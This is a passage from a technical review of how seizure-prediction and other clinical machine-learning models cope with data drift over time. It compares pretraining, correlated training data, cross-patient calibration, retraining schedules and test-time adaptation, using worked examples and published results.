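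These results do not show how quickly EEG training data become outdated. Hospital records change with treatments, coding systems and epidemics, and the models pool data from thousands of patients. In the Oxfordshire data, emergency patients provided about 3,900 positive examples a month, more than all the seizures the ten NeuroVista patients had in 16 years. A seizure model would take far longer to reach the point where more data stop helping, and the signal might have changed by then.

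The comparison with a random sample of equal size would also work for EEG. Running it on the NeuroVista recordings could show whether Kiral-Kornek and colleagues improved their model by removing old data, or whether a different mixture of old and new data would have worked better.

### Pretraining on other people's recordings

An engineer can also add data from other people. Researchers train a large network on many unlabelled recordings, usually by hiding parts of the signal and having the network reconstruct them. They then adapt the network to a specific task with a small amount of labelled data.

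Pretraining on other people's recordings could help with drift because they may include kinds of activity that a patient's brain has not yet shown. But the network would still have to learn what precedes a seizure during such activity, and Kiral-Kornek and colleagues found that the signs of an approaching seizure differed between patients.

Han, Gwon and colleagues (2025), in *DIVER-1*, pretrained networks on 5,310 hours of iEEG from 37 people. They tested how amount and similarity trade off by pretraining the same design on different datasets. The task was to tell from one second of iEEG whether a person watching a film was hearing speech. One pretraining set came from the same collection as the test recordings, which were of children and teenagers. The others came from adults in another country:

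| Pretraining data | ROC AUC for recognising speech |
|---|---|
| Same collection as the test data | 0.77 |
| Adults in another country, same amount | 0.71 |
| Adults in another country, about 16 times as much | 0.84 |
| Adults in another country, about 63 times as much | 0.85 |

With equal amounts of data, training on the more similar data worked better. Sixteen times as much of the less similar data more than made up for the difference, but increasing it another fourfold added less than 0.01. A second task, recognising the start of a sentence, showed the same pattern. This is the clearest evidence here that a large amount of data can compensate for low similarity, but the data differed between people and hospitals, not between earlier and later recordings of one person.

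The researchers also found that more recordings improved results more reliably than a larger network did. When no new recordings are available, a network can go through the old ones again. To describe the value of this, they used a formula from research on language models:

D = U[1 + R*(1 − e^(−R/R*))]

Here U is the amount of unique data, R is the number of extra passes through it, and R* is a constant estimated from experiments. D is the amount of new data that would be worth as much as the first pass and the extra passes together. D cannot exceed U(1 + R*), however many passes the network makes. In the experiments, performance generally improved up to 32 passes and declined slightly at 64. Like denser sampling, extra passes extract more from the same recordings but add no data from another period.

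Pretraining does not guarantee good results even without drift. *CORTEG* (2026) compared pretrained iEEG networks on two tasks with continuous outputs, one using finger data from nine people and the other using audio data from 16. For two earlier pretrained networks, BrainBERT and PopT, the correlation between predicted and correct values stayed below 0.07 on both tasks. A simple regression on the strength of high-frequency activity reached 0.34 on the finger task and 0.18 on the audio task. The paper's own method reached 0.55 and 0.34, so the result depends heavily on how researchers pretrain and adapt the network.

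*Neuroprobe* (Zahorodnii, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that includes the closest existing test of change over time. It uses 43 hours of iEEG from ten people aged 4 to 19, who had electrodes implanted for medical reasons and watched films during the recordings. In this test, researchers train a model on recordings from one film and test it on recordings from another film that the same person watched in a different session. This prevents the model from matching neighbouring moments, but the test session may come before the training session. Such hospital recordings also cannot show how the signals change over many months.

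When training and test data came from separate parts of the same film, the pretrained DIVER-1 network had an average ROC AUC of 0.678, compared with 0.669 for a small convolutional network without pretraining. This advantage is small, and the films' speech and images are very different from the faint signs of a coming seizure. Han and colleagues did report the best results on a separate seizure dataset, but that task was to detect seizures that had already begun.

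The evidence that pretraining protects a model from drift is thin, because none of these studies tested a pretrained network on recordings made months later from the same person. Researchers could run this test on the NeuroVista recordings by pretraining a network on nine patients, adapting it to the first months of the tenth, and scoring it in every later month alongside a small network trained only on the tenth patient. If the pretrained network started out more accurate but lost accuracy just as quickly, pretraining would have reduced overfitting and left the temporal gap unchanged. A slower decline would show that data from other people can partly replace the patient's own later recordings.

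## Whether less correlated training data closes the gap

Müller and colleagues' other proposed remedy is "less correlated" training data. Redundancy among the training clips is harmful because a clip that repeats the others adds little information, but it helps if the training clips resemble those on which the model will later be used. Spreading the training recordings over a longer time reduces redundancy but may also reduce that resemblance.

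### Six days in a row or six days in six months

Suppose again that an EEG feature fluctuates around a fixed average with standard deviation σ and a correlation time of 20 days. An engineer can record six clips, either one a day or one every 30 days. In both cases, the engineer sets up the model using the average of the six clips, and the patient uses it ten days after the last recording.

| | Six consecutive days | Every 30 days |
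|---|---|---|
| Average correlation among the training clips (redundancy) | 0.89 | 0.09 |
| Average correlation with the day of use (relevance) | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| Mean squared error in estimating the feature's long-run average | 0.91σ² | 0.24σ² |
| Mean squared error in estimating its value on the day of use | 0.84σ² | 0.98σ² |

The widely spaced clips are much better for estimating the long-run average, while the consecutive clips are somewhat better for estimating the value on the day of use. A threshold that has to work for years should therefore come from widely spaced recordings. If the engineer plans to replace it within two weeks, recent recordings may be the better choice, even though they are highly redundant.

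Recording clips further apart does not always make them less alike. If a patient's signal follows a 28-day cycle, clips recorded every 28 days all come from the same phase. These clips are redundant, and relevant only when the patient uses the device in that phase.

### Effective sample size

The effective sample size measures the cost of redundancy. Suppose n clips come in groups of m, such as the clips from one hour. A feature has variance σ² in each clip and correlation r between clips in the same group, and different groups are unrelated. The sum of one group has variance mσ² from the single clips plus m(m − 1)rσ² from the pairs, or mσ²[1 + (m − 1)r] in total. Adding up the n/m groups and dividing by n² gives the variance of the overall average:

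σ²[1 + (m − 1)r] / n

The average of n_eff independent clips has variance σ²/n_eff. The two are equal if

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Korshunova and colleagues report that Dog 3 had 1,512 training clips in the first seizure contest, 72 of them preictal. The clips came in one-hour sequences of six, so the 72 preictal clips cover only 12 hours, each before a different seizure. If clips from the same hour have a correlation of 0.8, the effective sample size is 72/(1 + 5 × 0.8), or about 14.

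The correlation of 0.8 is an assumption, and the true value will differ between features. A correlation of 0.5 would give an effective sample size of 21, and a correlation of 1 would give 12.

With a correlation of 0.8 between clips from the same hour, taking one clip from each hour would give 12 independent clips, and the other 60 clips would add the equivalent of only 2.4 more. Cutting each hour into 51 overlapping clips would raise the total from 14.4 to about 14.9, even if the overlap did not make the clips more alike.

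Discarding five of every six clips could still be a mistake. Korshunova and colleagues expect some clips in a preictal hour to show no sign of the coming seizure, so an engineer who kept one clip per hour might keep one of those.

The formula also treats different hours as unrelated, which is optimistic. Lead seizures in the contest could be as little as four hours apart, and all of Dog 3's training clips came from the first half of its recording. If clips from different hours had a correlation of 0.2 because they shared a slowly changing background, the 72 clips would be equivalent to only about 4 independent ones. Another 12 preictal hours from the same months would raise this to about 4.4, and adding more hours with that background could never raise it above 1/0.2 = 5. To exceed this limit, the engineer needs recordings with a different background.

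### Why removing redundancy leaves the shift

Redundancy increases sampling error, the random error that comes from having few examples, but does not change which states the training data come from. In the single-feature example with states A and B, an engineer with data only from state A sets the threshold at about 1. With as many clips as Dog 3 had and the same correlation of 0.8 within each hour, the threshold would typically be off by 0.13, compared with 0.06 if all the clips were independent.

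Both errors are tiny compared with the shift in the correct threshold, from 1 in state A to 3 in state B. An error of 0.13 in the threshold raises the error rate in state A by about 0.2 percentage points, while the move to state B raises it by 26 points. A model with hundreds of features has much more sampling error than a single threshold, so it would gain more from independent clips. But even unlimited independent clips from state A would leave the threshold at 1.

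Spreading the recordings over time reduces the shift if it adds states that occur in the later period. Suppose a patient spends a fifth of the time in one state, for weeks at a stretch, and seizures are equally likely in every state. If all 12 preictal hours come from a stretch spent in a single state, there is an 80% chance that none come from this state. If the same number of seizures are far enough apart for their states to be unrelated, the chance is 0.8¹², or about 7%.

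This improvement comes from covering more brain states rather than from having more independent samples. Like any benefit from older data, it occurs only if the brain returns to earlier states.

### Learning from dependent examples

*Learning from many trajectories* (Tu, Frostig and Soltanolkotabi, 2022) describes a common rule in learning theory that generalises the effective sample size. Under this rule, N correlated examples carry about as much information as N/τ independent ones. The mixing time τ is roughly the number of steps after which the state of a process no longer depends on where it started. Slow fluctuations make τ very large. For the feature with a correlation time of 20 days, a year of ten-minute clips (52,560 clips) estimates the average only about as well as ten independent clips.

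Many datasets, including Dog 3's, consist of separate sequences. *Nearly Instance-Optimal Parameter Recovery from Many Trajectories via Hellinger Localization* (2025) describes two ways earlier work counts such data. One counts each sequence as a single example, which would give 12 preictal examples for Dog 3. The other divides the total number of examples by the mixing time, which would give 14 if the mixing time were five clips.

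Tu and colleagues prove a more encouraging result for linear regression with p features, trained on k independent sequences of L examples each. If k is at least about as large as p, the worst-case error is of order p/(kL), the same as for kL independent examples. If k is smaller than p, the worst-case error can be about p/k times larger than with independent examples.

For example, with 1,000 examples and 50 features, and ignoring constant factors, a hundred sequences of 10 examples would do as well as 1,000 independent examples, but ten sequences of 100 could have five times the error. Dividing a fixed number of examples among more sequences therefore helps until there are about as many sequences as features, and makes little difference after that.

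This result does not show that Dog 3's 72 clips are nearly as good as 72 independent ones. In the regression problem, each example's label has its own independent random noise, so even very similar inputs provide separate measurements of the relation between input and label. But the six clips from a preictal hour share one label and one seizure, and anything unusual about that seizure affects all six. Tu and colleagues also assume that the training and test sequences come from the same process, which rules out drift.

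An experiment in physics comes closer to testing the effect of correlation by itself. *Learning Hamiltonians from Trajectory Data with Kernel Methods* (2026) concerns the task of learning a system's energy function from observations of its motion. The researchers always used 400 simulated observations, but varied how many independent trajectories they came from:

| Independent trajectories | Observations per trajectory |
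|---|---|
| 400 | 1 |
| 200 | 2 |
| 100 | 4 |
| 50 | 8 |
| 25 | 16 |

With the midpoint method, one way of approximating the motion between observations, the error rose steadily from the top of this list to the bottom. Less correlated data therefore gave lower error for the same amount of data. But fewer trajectories also cover less of the range of possible motions, which the researchers mention as part of the explanation. Redundancy and coverage changed together in the experiment, so it does not show how much each contributed.

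None of the biosignal studies discussed so far varied the correlation among training clips while keeping both their number and their relevance fixed. Yang and colleagues trained their control network on about as many interictal clips as the network they compared it with, but the clips came from different days, so their relevance changed. Müller and colleagues' claim that less correlated data could overcome the deficit therefore remains untested.

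The NeuroVista recordings would allow a direct test, because several patients had hundreds of seizures. Researchers could train one model on 72 clips from 12 preictal hours and another on one clip from each of 72 preictal hours in the same months, then test both on later months. If clips from the same hour had a correlation of 0.8, the effective sample sizes would be about 14 and 72. A third model, trained on 72 preictal hours from a much longer period, would show whether wider coverage helps once redundancy is low.

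### Recordings from other patients

Data from other people are the extreme case of low correlation, because one patient's seizures have no connection with another's. Each new patient adds recordings that are almost independent of the rest, though these may have little relevance to the person who will use the device.

*Methodological Issues in Evaluating Machine Learning Models for EEG Seizure Prediction* shows how large this drawback can be. The researchers used scalp EEG from CHB-MIT, a public dataset mostly of children, and from their own patients. With a random split, average accuracy was 79% on CHB-MIT and 82% on their own data. When they tested on each patient after training on the others, it fell to 50% and 51%, which is chance level for two equally common classes.

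Leakage in the random split probably explains part of this fall. But averages of 50% and 51% mean this model learned almost nothing from other patients that was useful for a new one, although individual results ranged from 35% to 79%.

Other researchers report better results. *A systematic review of cross-patient approaches for EEG epileptic seizure prediction* (Shafiezadeh, Duma and colleagues, 2024) found 21 studies that tested scalp-EEG models on new patients, about 4% of the field. Ten of them used no data from the new patient. These studies reported accuracies from 50% to 86%, where they gave them, except for one that reported 100%. The reviewers suspect that this study used a random split. Studies that also tested models on patients from the training data found lower performance on new patients.

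The other 11 studies adapted the model with some data from the new patient, and all reported an improvement. A few used nearly all of that patient's seizures, which would mean a long wait before the device could work. Some also created extra preictal examples by overlapping windows, which adds clips but hardly any independent information.

### Calibrating with one or two seizures

If a small amount of data from the new patient greatly improves a model trained on many others, relevance matters more than independence. *Calibrating Deep Learning Classifiers* provides the closest test. In *Calibrating Deep Learning Classifiers for Patient-Independent Electroencephalogram Seizure Forecasting* (2024), researchers trained models on all patients but one, then continued the training with one or two seizures from the remaining patient. They tested the models on the rest of that patient's data. Each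 dataset had eight test patients, and the table gives the average gain in accuracy over a model without calibration, in percentage points:

| Model | Seizures used | CHB-MIT | Hospital in Conegliano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 1 | 12 | 15 |
| Neural network | 2 | 16 | 23 |
| Boosted decision trees | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| Boosted decision trees | 2 | 10 | 13 |

Shafiezadeh and colleagues report that the neural network's accuracy was about 70% on both datasets after calibration. The first seizure provided only 15 minutes of preictal data and a similar amount of interictal data, whereas CHB-MIT had 89 seizures. Adding a second seizure raised the network's accuracy in every patient, but the increase was not statistically significant.

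Part of the gain may come from a change in how the signal was scaled. Before calibration, the researchers scaled each new patient's signal using the mean and standard deviation of the training patients. With calibration, they used those of the patient's own calibration recordings. The correct scale could improve accuracy even if the model learned nothing about what precedes that patient's seizures. Rescaling the signal without further training would show how much of the gain comes from scaling. It would also require no recorded seizure, so a patient could benefit from it on the first day.

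The experiment does not measure performance over time either. The researchers chose the second calibration seizure at random from those available, so it could come after some of the test data.

### Combining other patients' data with the patient's own

Calibration has a weakness that Wu, Yang and Sawan (2022), in *Bridging the Gap Between Patient-specific and Patient-independent Seizure Prediction via Knowledge Distillation*, try to avoid. When a network trained on many patients continues training on one, the new data can overwrite what it learned from the others. Their method uses two networks:

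1. The first network trains on recordings from ten patients.
2. A second network with the same design starts from random weights and trains on the eleventh patient.
3. During this second stage, both networks see the eleventh patient's data. Each has to predict the labels and also to match the other's outputs and internal features.
4. The second network makes the final predictions.

Wu and colleagues tested this method on 11 CHB-MIT patients with four existing network designs. It was 2.4 to 4.6 percentage points more accurate than the best version of ordinary continued training. For all four designs, the worst version alternated between the eleventh patient's data and everyone else's. A single network that keeps training on less relevant data may end up with a compromise that fits the new patient poorly, much as the second dog's network did with an unrepresentative meta-state.

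The method helped most in patients for whom training only on their own data had failed. In patient chb14, it raised one network's accuracy from 60% to 73% and its sensitivity from 18% to 71%. In patient chb01, the same network was already 99% accurate when trained only on the patient's own data, so its accuracy could hardly improve.

These figures are probably too high for a device in daily use. The researchers divided each patient's 20-second windows at random, and neighbouring preictal windows overlapped by a quarter, so a test window could share some signal with a training window. The comparison between methods is more reliable than the scores, because all the methods had this advantage. The study shows only that other patients' data can help a model on recordings from the same days, not that they help months later.

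Du, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BioFormer*, try to make other people's recordings more relevant by changing how the network processes them. They say models fail on new people because differences between individuals can hide the pattern that distinguishes the classes, and because a model can learn to recognise the people in its training data instead of the condition. They observe that recordings with the same label often have a similar spectrum but differ between people in the strength and timing of particular frequency bands. Their network adjusts the strength and timing of each band before it classifies the signal.

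Du and colleagues tested this approach between people rather than between earlier and later recordings. On six biosignal datasets, it raised the F1 score, the harmonic mean of sensitivity and precision, by up to 6 percentage points over earlier methods. It might reduce drift within one patient if the drift mainly rescales frequency bands, as the fall in band power after implantation does, but it would not help if the same spectrum came to indicate a different risk.

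### The SzCORE benchmark

The largest test of models on unseen patients concerns seizure detection, finding seizures that are already happening. *Quantifying the Generalization Gap in Seizure Detection* (Dan, Shahbazinia and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 competition that used SzCORE, a standard framework for scoring detection algorithms. The competition tested 28 algorithms, based on 20 designs, on 4,360 hours of scalp EEG from 65 patients at a Danish epilepsy centre. Three neurologists had marked the 398 seizures in the recordings. The recordings were private, so no team could train on them.

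The best algorithm in the competition had an F1 score of 32%. It found 37% of the seizures, and 29% of its detections were correct. Nearly all teams had reported much higher scores on data they had chosen themselves. One convolutional network had a reported F1 score of 80–90% but scored 3% in the competition, and a random forest went from 80% to 5%. For 15 of the 65 patients, the five best algorithms all scored zero.

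New patients explain only part of these falls. Two networks, eventNet and zhu-transformer, had trained on recordings from a single collection, at Temple University Hospital, so the patients in every other dataset were new to them:

| F1 score | eventNet | zhu-transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Siena, selected recordings | 53% | 48% |
| SeizeIT1, continuous recordings | 22% | 11% |
| Danish centre, continuous recordings | 14% | 19% |

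Both did far better on the selected recordings than on the continuous ones, where seizures are rarer and precision is therefore lower. Equipment and patients also differed between the hospitals, so the benchmark measures a combined gap between datasets and does not isolate the effect of any one change, including the passage of time.

The competition also allows a rough comparison of training data. Of the 20 designs, 15 used the Temple University seizure collection, and the best version of each scored between 2% and 32%. The five that did not use it scored between 2% and 6%. The two designs trained on three collections scored only 5% and 7%, so adding collections did not reliably help. Dan and colleagues did not control what the teams trained on, and stronger teams may have preferred the Temple University data. Retraining one design on each collection, with the same number of seizures from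 either many patients or few, would show whether more independent training examples improve detection in new patients.

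## Retraining and adapting the model after deployment

The usual reply to Müller and colleagues' argument is that engineers can update the model as the deployed device makes new recordings, which cover the months missing from the original training data.

Those who propose retraining a model after deployment accept that earlier recordings alone may not be enough. With regular retraining, each version has to work only until the next update. For example, the model used in December can be one trained in November instead of January, but any change in the signals since November can still cause errors.

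The earlier formula for steady drift shows how much regular retraining could help. With its made-up drift rate, each month between training and use adds 2 percentage points of error. A model retrained every k months is k/2 months old on average, so its age adds k points of error on average. Yearly retraining therefore adds 12 points, monthly 1 and weekly about 0.2, so most of the benefit comes from moving from yearly to monthly updates. This calculation covers only slow drift, because a sudden change can make even a day-old model wrong.

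The main ways of updating a model need different labels:

| Method | What happens | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled retraining | Engineers refit the model at fixed intervals, including the newest recordings | Labels for the newest recordings, before each update |
| Selecting past data | Engineers refit the model on the stored recordings that best match the present | Labels for the stored recordings, and a way to recognise a match |
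| Test-time adaptation | Software adjusts the model during use, with each new stretch of signal | Usually none, though some versions use occasional labels |

### Scheduled retraining

For a seizure-warning device, each round of retraining has four steps:

1. Wait for the labels. A clip counts as preictal only once a seizure has followed, and as interictal only once enough time has passed without one.
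2. Add the newly labelled clips to the training data and, if there is a limit, drop the oldest.
3. Refit the model and reset its alarm threshold.
4. Use the new version until the next scheduled date.

The clearest comparison of retraining schedules comes from an emergency department, where labels are plentiful. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) used 409,307 visits to Perth Children's Hospital to predict, on arrival, which children would need a bed. It compared nine retraining schedules with a model that was never retrained, running each through five years of records in time order. It measured both ROC AUC and daily bed error, the gap between predicted and actual admissions.

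| Retraining | ROC AUC | Average daily bed error |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 0.843 | 2.6 |
| Monthly | 0.844 | 2.7 |
| Every six months | 0.840 | 3.5 |
| Yearly | 0.837 | 4.1 |
| Never | 0.822 | 7.7 |

Without retraining, the model's ROC AUC fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024, and its bed error rose from 2.7 to 10.6. It still ranked children fairly well but predicted far too few admissions. The seizure model had a similar problem when its threshold no longer suited state B. Monthly retraining did not do significantly worse than weekly retraining and needed a quarter of the computing.

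In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found no significant difference between quarterly and half-yearly retraining at a general hospital in the same city. The average bed error was 4.5 with quarterly retraining, 4.0 with half-yearly retraining and 7.4 without retraining. Even with retraining, the error rose over the six years. The researchers always retrained on all earlier records, which they note can give recent changes too little weight.

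Seizures provide far fewer labels. Chen, Shiao and Cherkassky (2021), in *Online Prediction of Lead Seizures from iEEG Data*, used long recordings from four dogs and discarded the first 50 days after surgery. They counted a seizure as a lead seizure only if it followed three days without one, which left 28 to predict after the initial training. Every seven days, they retrained a linear classifier on the dog's most recent preictal segments, five at most, and about a week of the newest interictal data.

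The system predicted 23 of the 28 seizures. Averaged over the dogs, sensitivity was 84%, time in warning was 27%, and there were 0.71 false warnings a day. (The abstract gives 0.78, which is the paper's figure for a simpler version of the system.)

In one dog, the system missed only one seizure, which came after a two-month gap in the recording had left no fresh interictal data for retraining. Chen and colleagues think the gap made this seizure very hard to predict. That is plausible, but one seizure is weak evidence, because the system also missed 4 of the other dogs' 23 seizures and they do not attribute those misses to gaps.

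In their other, more informative experiment, they kept the weekly schedule but picked the interictal data at random from the whole training period instead of using the newest. Sensitivity fell from 84% to 53% while time in warning was almost unchanged at 26%, so the margin over chance fell from 57 to 27 percentage points. The results varied widely between repeats.

This agrees with Yang and colleagues' finding that using interictal data from the right period can matter more than using more data. The two studies are not fully independent, though. One of the four dogs had 45 seizures in eight clusters over 475 days, so it is almost certainly the first dog that Yang and colleagues studied.

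Chen and colleagues did not test a model without retraining, so their results do not show how much the weekly retraining helped. This omission is common. *Removing artefacts and periodically retraining improve performance of neural network-based seizure prediction* lists several earlier groups that retrained their models, including the group that used the moving window on the NeuroVista recordings, and reports that only Nejedly and colleagues verified that retraining improved performance.

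In *Perturbation‐induced responses improved seizure forecasting in epileptic rats*, researchers divided each recording into ten successive phases and trained a new seizure-forecasting model in each, because the brain's responses to deliberate perturbations changed over time. But they chose the model's five input features from average results across all ten phases, so even the earliest models benefited from later data.

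### Selecting past data by similarity to the present

A fixed window drops old recordings even if the brain has just returned to the state they came from. Selection methods search the stored data for the parts that match the present. In 2024, researchers tested three such methods on scalp recordings from 37 patients with temporal lobe epilepsy, retraining after each seizure on data from the last three:

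- One method tried windows of different lengths, in steps of an hour, and kept the window with the lowest estimated error.
- Another fitted a linear model to each combination of past seizures and kept the combination whose weights were closest to those from the latest seizure alone.
- A third trained a separate classifier on each hour of data and gave more weight to those that were accurate in the two hours before the latest seizure.

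All three infer the current state from the latest seizure, so they can adapt to a new state only after a seizure has occurred in it.

The window method did best, with an average sensitivity of 75%. It beat chance in 33 of the 37 patients (89%), compared with 46% for a control trained with a standard procedure. It gave 1.03 false alarms per hour, counting only time when a new alarm could sound. If each warning lasted 30 minutes, the warning light would be on for about a third of the time. The researchers consider this false alarm rate too high for a warning device.

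The 89% is probably too high. Patients had fewer than three test seizures on average, and seven had only one. To test for chance, the researchers compared each patient's sensitivity with the average from 30 sets of randomly placed seizure times, but they did not account for luck in the patient's measured sensitivity. A patient could therefore pass the test if their only test seizure happened to fall within a warning.

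The control also discarded interictal clips to balance the two classes, while the adaptive methods kept them and adjusted their weights, which may explain part of the difference. Recordings averaged less than six days per patient, so the study could not test whether selection finds useful data from months earlier.

The newest hospital records are also not always the best match for later data. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* reports results for models that were each trained on a single year of Hong Kong data and tested on data from 2018. The ROC AUC for predicting death was 0.852 with training data from 2008 and 0.878 with data from 2017, but the highest value, 0.881, came from 2013. The difference between 2013 and 2017 is small enough to be due to chance.

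### Learning from unlabelled signals

Test-time adaptation avoids the wait for labels. A common version adjusts the model to make its predictions more confident:

1. The model gives each new clip a probability p_k for each class k.
2. Software calculates the entropy, −Σ p_k log p_k, which is zero for a certain prediction and highest when all classes are equally likely.
3. It changes a small set of the model's parameters to lower the average entropy.

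These steps don't check whether the confident predictions are correct, so the model can learn from its own errors. Self-training, a simpler related method, shows when this is likely. In the single-feature example, the suitable threshold is 1 for state A and 3 for state B. Suppose the patient moves from A to B. Software then repeatedly labels the new clips with the current threshold, averages the feature in each group and moves the threshold to the midpoint of the two averages.

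If half the clips are preictal, the threshold correctly settles at 3. If only 0.6% are preictal, as in the full recording of one contest dog, it settles near 2, in the middle of the interictal clips, and about half of those clips trigger a false warning.

The same procedure can make a working model worse. If the patient stays in state A and 0.6% of clips are preictal, the threshold drifts from 1 to about 0. The model then gives false warnings on about half of all interictal clips, up from 16%, although the signal has not changed.

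A safer rule relies on seizures being rare. Nearly all recent clips are interictal, so their average is close to the interictal average, and a threshold set 1 above it would be about right in both states. This rule needs no labels from the new state, but it assumes that the preictal average moves with the interictal one, which cannot be confirmed without labels.

*Test-Time Adaptation for EEG Foundation Models* (Lee, Pradeepkumar and Sun, 2026) tested three general-purpose methods on four large pretrained EEG networks and five datasets. Tent lowers entropy as described above. SHOT lowers entropy but also learns from guessed labels and adjusts much more of the network. T3A leaves the network unchanged and updates only a template for each class by averaging new clips that the network confidently assigns to that class.

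Tent and SHOT usually made predictions worse. When a network called CBraMod classified sleep stages from electrodes in the ear, both methods lowered its balanced accuracy (the average accuracy across classes) by more than 6 percentage points, while T3A raised it by 5. T3A's largest average gain was 19 points, for one network detecting seizures in CHB-MIT. But all three methods reduced performance on a dataset of normal and abnormal EEGs.

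Lee and colleagues tested adaptation without labels on new patients, datasets and devices, and found that it can harm EEG models. They say that change over time still needs to be tested, so their results do not show how such adaptation would affect one patient's model over several months.

### RECAST

Jo and colleagues examined which stored samples an adapting model should learn from. Under gradual drift, the newest samples represent the present best. Just after an abrupt transition, most of the recent samples come from the state that has ended, and an older sample may be a better match. Their method, RECAST, weighs recency against context, meaning similarity to the current signal. They applied it to a network that estimates blood pressure from continuous recordings of the pulse and heart, with an occasional reference reading as a label. For each new segment of signal, the software works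 as follows:

1. It keeps up to 64 earlier segments with a blood-pressure reading and up to 64 without one.
2. It gives each stored segment i the score Sim(i) × e^(−λaᵢ). Sim(i) measures how similar the network's internal representations of the stored and current segments are, with a maximum of 1. The segment's age is aᵢ, and λ sets how fast old segments lose value.
3. It discards segments with low scores. It also discards those for which the network's estimates vary too much when parts of the network are switched off at random, and this test is stricter for older segments.
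4. It adjusts the network on up to 32 of the highest-scoring segments, with labelled segments making up about a quarter of a full batch, and then estimates the current blood pressure.

For example, a recent segment with a similarity of 0.70 scores 0.70 after almost no discount for age. An older segment with a similarity of 0.95 and a discount factor of 0.90 scores 0.86, so it ranks higher.

Jo and colleagues tested RECAST on 279 sessions from surgery and intensive care, where the network received a reading for every tenth ten-second segment. They also tested it on 2,244 emergency patients, with cuff readings for about 2% of one-minute segments. The table adds together the average errors for systolic and diastolic pressure, in mmHg:

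| Method | Surgery and intensive care | Emergency department |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 24.21 | 29.52 |
| Adaptation from unlabelled signals only | 25.60 | 31.58 |
| Adaptation with occasional labels, newest samples | 10.05 | 20.04 |
| RECAST | 9.51 | 19.44 |

In the version of RECAST with occasional labels, about 95% of the improvement over no adaptation also occurred without sample selection. Selecting samples reduced the remaining error by 5% in the first dataset and 3% in the second, with improvements in 75% of sessions and 55% of patients. Adapting with unlabelled signals alone made the estimates worse.

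Even this small gain depends on the settings, and Jo and colleagues used the ones that scored best in these tests. When they let old samples lose value more slowly, the error in the first dataset rose to 10.50, which is higher than the error from using the newest samples without selection. Ignoring similarity raised the error almost as much, to 10.39.

Seizure prediction would be a harder setting for RECAST because the true risk of a seizure, unlike blood pressure, can't be measured on demand. RECAST's store of 64 ten-second segments also holds only about 11 minutes of unlabelled signal, so it could not retrieve data from a meta-state that ended a month earlier.

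### Training for robustness in advance

Another approach is to build a model that needs fewer updates. Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022) tested this approach on intensive care records from MIMIC-IV in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*. They trained neural networks on patients from 2008–2010 to predict death, a long stay, sepsis (a life-threatening response to infection) and the need for a ventilator, then tested them on later patients.

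Sepsis prediction deteriorated most, with a drop in ROC AUC of 0.090 by 2017–2019. The shift was also larger for long stays than for death or ventilation. Guo and colleagues translated the sepsis results into errors among 100 patients, 11 of whom develop sepsis:

| Training data | Test years | Missed cases, out of 11 | False alarms, out of 89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2010 | 2008–2010 | 4 | 25 |
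| 2008–2010 | 2017–2019 | 5 | 32 |
| 2008–2016 | 2017–2019 | 3 | 29 |
| 2008–2016, plus unlabelled 2017–2019 records | 2017–2019 | 3 | 28 |
| 2017–2019 | 2017–2019 | 4 | 23 |

Adding labelled data up to 2016 helped, but two more elaborate approaches added little further improvement. Domain generalisation trains the model to use patterns that hold in every training period, for example by making the network's internal representations of the periods similar. Unsupervised domain adaptation also uses unlabelled records from the new period, up to 1,500 in this case. Some of these methods did slightly better than ordinary training on the same years, and others did slightly worse.

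The settings selected in tuning tended to give the special methods little influence, and stronger settings did not help. Guo and colleagues did not test why, but they cite earlier work in which matching the distributions of two periods, which adds no new labels, failed when the outcome rate or the relation between features and outcome had changed.

Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*, had more success in predicting suicide attempts from the records of mental health patients in a Boston hospital group. Their method, ADAPT, has three steps:

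1. Fit a separate model to each past year and to the current year.
2. Form weighted mixtures of these models and keep the mixtures that still predict current patients adequately.
3. Choose the final model that has the lowest worst-case error if any of the remaining mixtures turns out to describe the future.

The researchers measured ageing as the share of a model's margin over chance (its ROC AUC minus 0.5) that it lost compared with a newly trained one. After eight years, ADAPT had lost 7.7%, an ordinary model trained on all years up to its training date had lost 12.1%, and a model trained on a single year had lost more than 17%. ADAPT also aged slowly when they applied the Boston models to patients at Duke University's hospitals, losing 2.6% in two years.

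ADAPT relies on future data resembling a mixture of past data, much as a seizure model may rely on earlier brain states returning. Xiong and colleagues say that an unprecedented event, such as a new pandemic, would require other measures. ADAPT also needs enough labelled cases to fit a model to each period, and a single patient with a few seizures a month could hardly provide them.

### Late labels, feedback and forgetting

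A patient who has two seizures a month at random times has none in about 63% of weeks, so weekly retraining would mostly update the interictal data. In one of the dogs that Chen and colleagues studied, lead seizures were on average 62 days apart, so five preictal examples spanned about eight months, while the interictal examples came from about the last week. A classifier trained on such data could partly learn to distinguish old signals from new ones instead of preictal signals from interictal ones.

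Retraining can also turn a device's errors into training data. Suppose an implant detects seizures by line length and misses some because line length has fallen since surgery. The software would then label the hours before those seizures as interictal, and the next version of the model would learn to classify their warning signs as interictal too. Successful treatment creates a similar problem. If a patient takes a fast-acting drug after a correct warning and no seizure follows, the software records the warning as a false alarm.

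Dropping old data also removes examples of states that may return. In one of the dogs Yang and colleagues studied, a state returned after about ten months. A common remedy is replay, which mixes a stored sample of old data into each update. *Personalization on a Budget* (2025) cites an earlier use of replay in personalised seizure detection. However, mixing states lowered the scores for the dog whose earlier state returned, so a model that uses replay also needs a way to tell the states apart.

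### Checking a model that keeps changing

Each update produces a new model, which may be worse than the old one. If engineers retrained the model every month, a patient with two seizures a month would provide only two new seizures for testing each version. That is too few to show reliably whether a version meets a standard such as the NeuroVista trial's 65% sensitivity. A model with a true sensitivity of 60% would predict both seizures 36% of the time, and one with a true sensitivity of 80% would miss at least one seizure 36% of the time.

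Faster adaptation produces too many model versions to check individually. Updating after every ten-second segment, as RECAST does, would produce 8,640 a day. Xiong and colleagues write that frequent retraining is rarely feasible in clinics because of regulatory hurdles and the cost of expert labels and computing.

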